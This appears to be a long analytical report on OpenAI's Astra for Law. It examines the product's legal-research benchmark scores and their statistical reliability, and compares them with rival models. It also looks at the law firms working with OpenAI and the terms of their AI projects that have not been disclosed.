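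A tool can save time at this level of accuracy. Artificial Lawyer argued in September that models don't need to reach 99.9 per cent to be useful if an experienced lawyer supervises them. Suppose a lawyer takes four hours to research a question and one hour to check an AI answer, and has to redo every failed answer from scratch. Researching 100 questions would take 400 hours without AI, about 345 with GPT-6 Astra and web search, and 284 with Astra for Law. The 15-point improvement would more than double the time saved, from 55 hours to 116.

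But that calculation assumes the lawyer catches every bad answer. Drozdov and colleagues warn that these systems' fluent, well-organised answers can look authoritative even when the main conclusion is wrong.

### How reliable the comparison is

The sample was only 200 questions, so the pass rate for Astra for Law has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. The margin for GPT-6 Astra is nearly the same.

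The gap is more certain than those margins suggest, because both systems answered the same questions and tend to get the same hard ones wrong. Drozdov and colleagues measured the correlation between models' results on the same question at 0.40. Applying that figure here puts the true gap between about 8 and 23 points. The legal additions very probably helped, but the real benefit could be from half to one and a half times the published one.

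The score of 38.7 per cent is slightly odd, because it equals 77.4 of the 200 questions. Averaging over repeated runs would explain it, since 232 passes in three runs rounds to 38.7 per cent and 387 passes in five runs is exactly 38.7 per cent. Leaving out one question that failed to run would also explain it, since 77 out of 199 rounds to the same figure. It is unclear which happened. Averaging would make the score a little more dependable, because a model can pass a question on one attempt and fail it on the next.

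A bigger concern is that developers can get access to the questions used to score their products. Vals AI splits its questions into five public samples, a private validation set of 200 and a test set of 208. OpenAI used the validation set, which Vals AI licenses to outside companies. A developer with access could keep adjusting its product's instructions until the score rose, and the score would then overstate how well the product handles new questions. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but Vals AI keeps the test set to itself to prevent the problem.

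### The two search results

OpenAI also measured how well Astra for Law finds legal sources. On questions about case law, Astra for Law found 24 per cent more of the reference cases, presumably those the question-writers expected a good answer to use. On a separate, audited set of questions, it retrieved up to 54 per cent more of the target passages from the correct opinions. This figure is unrelated to the 54 per cent pass rate.

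Both are relative gains, and Riley gives no starting point for either. A rise from 50 cases in 100 to 62 is a 24 per cent gain, and so is a rise from 75 to 93, but the second system would be far more useful to a lawyer. "Up to" also means 54 per cent was the best of several results. It is unclear who audited the questions.

Better search should lead to better answers. When Drozdov and colleagues took away the models' search tools, pass rates fell by 22.5 points on average, and by 34.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8. But models also have to deal with conflicts between the cases they find. Every model on Vals AI's August leaderboard scored 6 to 17 points lower on questions that required reconciling different courts, jurisdictions or sets of rules. Such conflicts are common in real disputes, where each side usually has some authority in its favour.

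### How rival systems compare

| System | Passed | Questions | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 208, test set | Vals AI, August |
| Astra for Law | 54.0% | 200, validation set | OpenAI, September |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49.5% | 208, test set | Vals AI, August |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.1% | 208, test set | Vals AI, August |
| GPT-6 Astra, with Vals AI's research tools | 39.4% | 208, test set | Vals AI, November |
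| GPT-6 Astra, with web search only | 38.7% | 200, validation set | OpenAI, September |

Vals AI chose the two sets to match in subject and difficulty, so a rough comparison is reasonable. Astra for Law was about level with the best general-purpose model of the summer. By 5 November the top score on the leaderboard had risen only slightly, to 55.77 per cent, and Astra for Law wasn't listed. OpenAI claimed in the title of its November announcement that the product "leads in legal intelligence", but the September score doesn't establish a lead. The updated version may score higher.

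GPT-6 Astra did surprisingly badly for a new flagship model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, scored almost 9 points higher on the same test set, so some of the gain from the legal additions may only have made up for that shortfall. But Sol took about 77 minutes and cost $21.61 per question, compared with about 31 minutes and $6.76 for Claude Opus 5.

Vals AI's research tools include a search of CourtListener, the database that supplies Astra for Law's cases. GPT-6 Astra scored about the same with those tools as it did in OpenAI's test with web search alone. This suggests that access to the cases doesn't explain the whole improvement, and that OpenAI's instructions or its way of searching also matter. The evidence is indirect because the two tests used different questions and possibly different settings.

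An overall score also doesn't show how much results vary by subject. Claude Opus 5 passed 76.7 per cent of health law questions but only 40.9 per cent of family law questions. It passed 62.8 per cent in business and commercial law, the category closest to the five firms' deal work. It is unclear how Astra for Law did in each subject.

### Independent tests since September

Vals AI would be the obvious organisation to test Astra for Law. The obstacle may be that the product has no API version, which testers normally use to send hundreds of questions automatically. Drozdov and colleagues published their paper in October, but they tested models released between February and June.

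In November, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures released early results from a test of how well 23 models could guide members of the public with civil legal problems, such as eviction. The models explained the law better than they directed people to local services, where they met only 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). These results are of little use for judging how well AI does the work of a large law firm.

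### Why research scores don't carry over to the firms' tools

OpenAI's engineers built the firms' tools on ChatGPT Enterprise, so the 54 per cent may not even apply to the underlying system. The work also differs from legal research, where the question specifies what to look for and the answer is in public law. A diligence system has to find problems that nobody has asked about, and a redline depends on the firm's playbook and on what the client will accept. Drozdov and colleagues left out negotiation and drafting choices because those have no single correct answer that a marker could check.

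*JurisBench* (2026), a test of AI on professional legal work, found that leading models did markedly worse when they had to complete a sequence of tasks, because early errors carried through to later steps. In a data room, for example, matching an amendment to the wrong contract could make every finding about that customer unreliable.

Different models also do well at different kinds of legal work. Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results* ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first for corporate transactions and investment funds, and GPT-5.5 first for regulated industries and emerging companies. Harvey offers models from several companies, so it has no obvious reason to favour one. A firm choosing a model for deal work would learn more from Harvey's corporate results than from Vals AI's research scores.

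Thomson Reuters (2026) argued in August that producing work lawyers consider complete and usable is a "materially different standard" from doing well on a public benchmark. The company competes with OpenAI, but the point is fair. The five firms are well placed to apply that standard because they have the documents and lawyers to judge the results.

No such results are publicly known for any of the firms' tools, whether for missed problems, false alarms or the speed that Ropes & Gray hopes to reach. The firms may well have tested the tools privately, since a partner would want some evidence before relying on one for a client.

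### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would use documents from finished deals and measure missed problems, false alarms and the time lawyers spend. Missed problems and false alarms mean something different for each tool.

| Tool | Test documents | Missed issue | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell's agreement analyzer | Old drafts with known traps | A harmful clause left unmarked | A redline to a clause the client could accept |
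| Ropes & Gray's diligence system | Data rooms from completed deals | A customer's right to leave that isn't in the report | A consent that the deal doesn't require |
| Cooley's GO Public | Successive versions of a Form S-1 | A statement that a change in the deal has made false | A change to a statement that was still true |

Any measure of lawyer time has to include checking the AI's output. In an invented test, a data room contains 20 serious problems. A team of lawyers spends 120 hours on it, finds 17 and raises 10 false alarms. The AI system takes an hour, finds 19 and raises 81 false alarms. If a lawyer needs 15 minutes to check each of the 100 items it flags, that adds 25 hours, making the system less than five times as fast as the lawyers rather than 120 times.

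The system also found two more problems than the team, but that could easily be luck. A test would need about 140 known problems for each method, or seven data rooms like this one, to reliably tell a 95 per cent catch rate from an 85 per cent one. The firm should also weight the problems by cost, because missing one $50 million liability is worse than missing five late-payment clauses.

If the system flags something that isn't in the answer key, it may have found a real problem that the original lawyers missed. Senior lawyers should therefore examine it before counting it as a false alarm, without knowing whether a person or the system found it. The test must also exclude any deals used to build or adjust the tool.

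The most useful test would compare lawyers working with the tool to lawyers working without it, since that is the choice a firm faces. The testers could also plant a few mistakes in the tool's output and count how many the reviewers catch. A second reviewer missed mistakes in Sullivan & Cromwell's April court filing, so a firm can't assume that human review will catch everything.

In February 2025, Vals AI, an outside evaluator, tested products from Harvey, Thomson Reuters and two other vendors on tasks that included redlining and extracting information from documents. A follow-up that October compared AI products with human lawyers on legal research and found the AI at least as accurate, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). OpenAI's September results include no score for human lawyers, so they don't show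 whether 54 per cent is better or worse than a junior associate's score would be on the same questions.

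## What business ties link the firms to OpenAI, and what have they not disclosed?

Four of the five firms have done legal work for OpenAI, and the fifth, Ropes & Gray, represented investors in a company that OpenAI set up. None of the five is known to have published the terms of its AI project, so outsiders can't tell who pays for the tools, who owns them or what OpenAI may reuse.

### Legal work for OpenAI and its investors

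Sullivan & Cromwell has worked for OpenAI since at least February 2023, when it advised on the third phase of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, according to the firm's *S&C Advises OpenAI in its Partnership with Microsoft* (2023). It also advised on the agreement that replaced those terms in October 2025. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, according to the firm's *OpenAI and Microsoft Reach Deal for Next Chapter of Landmark Partnership* (2025). The firm's AI page also lists its work on OpenAI's deals with AMD, Oracle, Google Cloud, CoreWeave, Cerebras and Amazon, so its lawyers have negotiated contracts for much of the computing capacity OpenAI depends on.

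The same page shows that Sullivan & Cromwell also works for OpenAI's business partners and rivals. It advised Broadcom on a project to make custom chips with OpenAI. In February 2026 it advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on its sale to SpaceX. Lawyers' conduct rules generally let a firm act for two competitors on unrelated matters, and large companies often agree in advance that their lawyers may negotiate against them. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI objected to the Broadcom work.

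Wachtell Lipton represented OpenAI when SoftBank pledged to invest $40 billion in it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wachtell, Sullivan & Cromwell, MoFo Get AI Giants' Deal Work* (April 2025). The firm then defended OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, against a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused them of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. After a three-week trial, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to Wachtell Lipton's *Savitt & Eddy recognized as "Litigators of the Week"*. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (18 May 2026) reported the verdict four months before OpenAI launched Astra for Law.

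In May 2025 Cooley advised io Products, a hardware company co-founded by the designer Jony Ive, on its sale to OpenAI for about $6.5 billion (Cooley, 2025). A year later Cooley advised OpenAI itself on the creation of the OpenAI Deployment Company and on its purchase of Tomoro. According to Cooley's *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro*, the purchase was to bring in about 150 forward-deployed engineers and deployment specialists. Staff of this kind build custom tools for OpenAI's customers.

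Ropes & Gray represented Advent and Bain, two investors in the Deployment Company, which the firm said would start with more than $4 billion. The firm also acted for them and a third investor, Brookfield, on the commercial agreements. Its job in those negotiations was to get good terms for its clients, not for OpenAI. No legal work by Ropes & Gray for OpenAI is publicly known.

OpenAI also chose Cooley and Wachtell to prepare its stock-market listing, according to The Information, which relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. If the filing becomes public, it should name OpenAI's lawyers, which would confirm or correct The Information's report. It would also have to disclose any substantial financial interest those lawyers hold in the company. It probably wouldn't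 reveal the terms of a law firm's AI project, because such a contract is tiny for a company valued at $852 billion.

### Latham's copyright work

Latham & Watkins is one of three main firms defending OpenAI against copyright claims, along with Morrison & Foerster and Keker, Van Nest & Peters, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025). Renny Hwang, the OpenAI deputy general counsel who discussed the choice of firms, was an associate at Latham before 2010.

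Latham partner Andrew Gass is defending OpenAI against The New York Times and has won the dismissal of most of the claims in two proposed class actions in California. Gass has also represented Anthropic and Perplexity, both competitors of OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *Top Intellectual Property Lawyers 2026* (2026).

The New York case was still active on 29 October, when the copyright scholar Matthew Sag filed a brief in it as an outside party. Judge Sidney Stein was then considering whether training AI models on copyrighted books and news articles is fair use, as Sag explained in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*. So Latham was very probably defending OpenAI in court while helping it design permission rules for law firms.

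The two jobs overlap in one area, the risks of stored data. The 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT conversations came out of the copyright litigation, so a firm that defended OpenAI in that litigation should understand those risks, which is useful when writing rules on confidential client work.

### Adviser, customer and public example

A law firm can advise OpenAI, buy its products and appear in its publicity at the same time. Sullivan & Cromwell clearly does all three, since it uses a tool built on ChatGPT Enterprise. Cooley probably does too. It is less clear whether Latham and Wachtell do, because they may be helping to design or test a product without having bought it.

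A firm that already works for OpenAI may have joined the project to please an important client, or because it was easier to arrange with people the firm knows. Its involvement is therefore weaker evidence that it compared OpenAI with its competitors and preferred it. Readers may still assume that all five famous firms named at the launch made that comparison and chose OpenAI, and they may be right. Reuters listed the five firms without mentioning that any of them represented OpenAI.

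The firms' silence about problems is also weak evidence that the tools work well. A company's lawyers rarely criticise it in public, and they have a duty not to reveal what they learn while representing it. If one of these firms found a tool disappointing, it would probably tell OpenAI privately and use something else.

But a firm has strong reasons not to use a bad tool just to please OpenAI. If the tool missed a serious liability in a client's deal, the firm could face a negligence claim and lose other clients. A firm that has worked closely with OpenAI may also judge OpenAI's promises better than an ordinary customer would.

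The ABA's Rule 1.8 covers lawyers' business dealings with clients. The terms must be fair to the client and set out in writing. The lawyer must also advise the client in writing to consider getting independent legal advice, and the client must consent in writing. The rule mainly protects clients who might trust their lawyer too much. OpenAI, whose legal department had roughly 90 lawyers in October 2025, is unlikely to be one of them. The rule exempts ordinary purchases of products that a client sells to everyone. That exemption would normally cover a ChatGPT Enterprise subscription but might not cover a jointly developed tool. There is no evidence that any of the five firms failed to follow the rule.

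None of the firms is known to have commented on how its legal work for OpenAI relates to its AI project. No legal-ethics specialist seems to have discussed the question publicly either.

### Why OpenAI might have chosen these firms anyway

Any AI company selling to lawyers would want these leading firms as customers. Sullivan & Cromwell had passed all its rivals in AI-related deal work by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell's Tech Strategy Seals $1 Trillion in Deals* (2026). OpenAI also buys so much legal advice that almost any list of top American firms would include some that work for it.

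Anthropic benefits from big firms' names too. In Fortune (2026), Christopher Kercher, a partner at Quinn Emanuel, described building the firm's litigation platform on Claude "with virtually no coding background". Kercher needed the platform for a real trial and briefed the model much as one would a partner who joined the case halfway through.

OpenAI also has projects with Dentons and Willkie, which are not among the five. Willkie was one of the first law firms to collaborate directly with OpenAI in this way, according to The Global Legal Post's *Willkie Farr partners with OpenAI to accelerate development of proprietary tech*.

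Neither legal ties to OpenAI nor size and deal volume explains the whole list. Reuters doesn't name Morrison & Foerster or Keker, which have legal ties to the company, or Kirkland & Ellis, which has the size and deal volume. The list may be incomplete, and Keker has less use for deal tools because it concentrates on litigation. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI wanted prestigious firms with suitable work and found it easiest to start with lawyers it already knew.

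### Who has spoken publicly

Two firms have discussed their AI projects in their own names. For the other three, the public account comes from OpenAI.

| Firm | Its AI project with OpenAI | Its legal work involving OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Spoke in its own name: an announcement and an interview with a partner | Listed on its website |
| Ropes & Gray | Spoke in its own name: a statement from its chair | Its work for investors is on its website |
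| Cooley | Only OpenAI's account | Announced on its website |
| Latham & Watkins | Only OpenAI's account | Described in a profile on its website |
| Wachtell Lipton | Only OpenAI's account | Trial victory reported on its website |

The three firms that have stayed quiet about their AI projects may have less to show. They advertise their legal work for OpenAI, so embarrassment about the connection doesn't explain their silence. A court victory or a completed deal is easy to describe, while an AI project may still be a prototype. Latham's rules and Wachtell's work on legal judgement would also be harder to present than a tool with a name and a definite task.

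### The undisclosed terms

Neither OpenAI nor any of the firms has published what the projects cost. Sugue reports that Ropes & Gray "did not disclose financial terms". The firms may pay full price, or OpenAI may supply some engineering at a discount in return for publicity and advice.

If a firm already does legal work for OpenAI, even a published price for its tool could be misleading. In an invented example, OpenAI spends $30 million a year with a law firm, which wants a tool that costs $3 million to build. OpenAI could charge the firm $3 million and pay its legal bills in full, or build the tool for free and get 10 per cent off those bills. Both sides end up in the same financial position either way, but under the second arrangement the firm could truthfully say it paid nothing, and a competitor who heard this would badly underestimate the cost of such a tool. There is no sign that any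 of the five firms has an arrangement like this.

Different parties may own different parts of a custom tool. OpenAI owns the model, and a firm would almost certainly keep its playbooks and precedents. It is less clear who owns the instructions, the connecting software and the test questions. Sugue calls Ropes & Gray's system "proprietary", which suggests that the firm has rights over it but doesn't show which ones. If a firm owned the instructions, software and test questions, it could adapt them for another company's model or sell them to clients. If OpenAI owned them, a firm that stopped working with OpenAI might take little more than its own documents.

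An exclusivity agreement could restrict either side. The firms seem free to use other suppliers, since Ropes & Gray works with Hebbia and Latham with Harvey. It is less clear whether OpenAI can build a similar diligence system for one of Ropes & Gray's competitors. A firm that spent months teaching engineers its methods would want at least a head start. Dentons was more open, describing its own arrangement as non-exclusive and open-ended, as Shortall reported, so a firm can evidently disclose that much without revealing anything sensitive.

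OpenAI's promise not to train its models on business customers' data doesn't settle how its engineers may use what they learn from working with the firms. Technology contracts sometimes include a residuals clause, which lets a supplier's staff reuse general knowledge they remember from a project but not copy the customer's documents. Suppose an engineer working with Cooley learned that increasing the size of a share offering can make a statement about the founder's control false. Under such a clause, the engineer could probably build a check for that error for another law firm. Most people would consider that fair, but it is less clear whether reusing a firm's detailed method for ranking contract risks would be. It is unknown whether any of the five contracts has a residuals clause.

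**Telling clients.** None of the firms is known to have published a notice to clients about when it uses its OpenAI tool. They may explain this privately in engagement letters. The ABA's guidance requires a client's informed consent only in some situations. Requirements may become stricter in California, where the legislature passed rules on lawyers' use of generative AI shortly before the launch, according to the title of a September memo from Sullivan & Cromwell.

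Clients that compete with OpenAI have a particular reason to ask whether the firms use its tools on their documents. Sullivan & Cromwell has advised xAI and Thinking Machines, another AI developer, and Latham has represented Anthropic. Those companies might not want their contracts on OpenAI's servers, even if OpenAI never trained on them. The firms could keep such clients' work out of the tools altogether, and may already do so. Such a ban would also test Latham's work on client instructions, because it would be of little use if one lawyer forgot it.

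No firm has announced lower prices for work done with its tool. It is also unclear whether any will charge clients separately for using it or treat it as an ordinary office cost. A large discount would be easy to advertise, so the lack of an announcement suggests that the firms haven't settled on one or prefer to negotiate with each client.

The early firms have had no exclusive claim to Astra for Law since OpenAI widened applications in November, but it is unclear whether their custom tools are exclusive. No public information on price, ownership or reuse is known for any of the five firms, although John Savva may have mentioned some of these terms in his October interview about Sullivan & Cromwell's analyzer.
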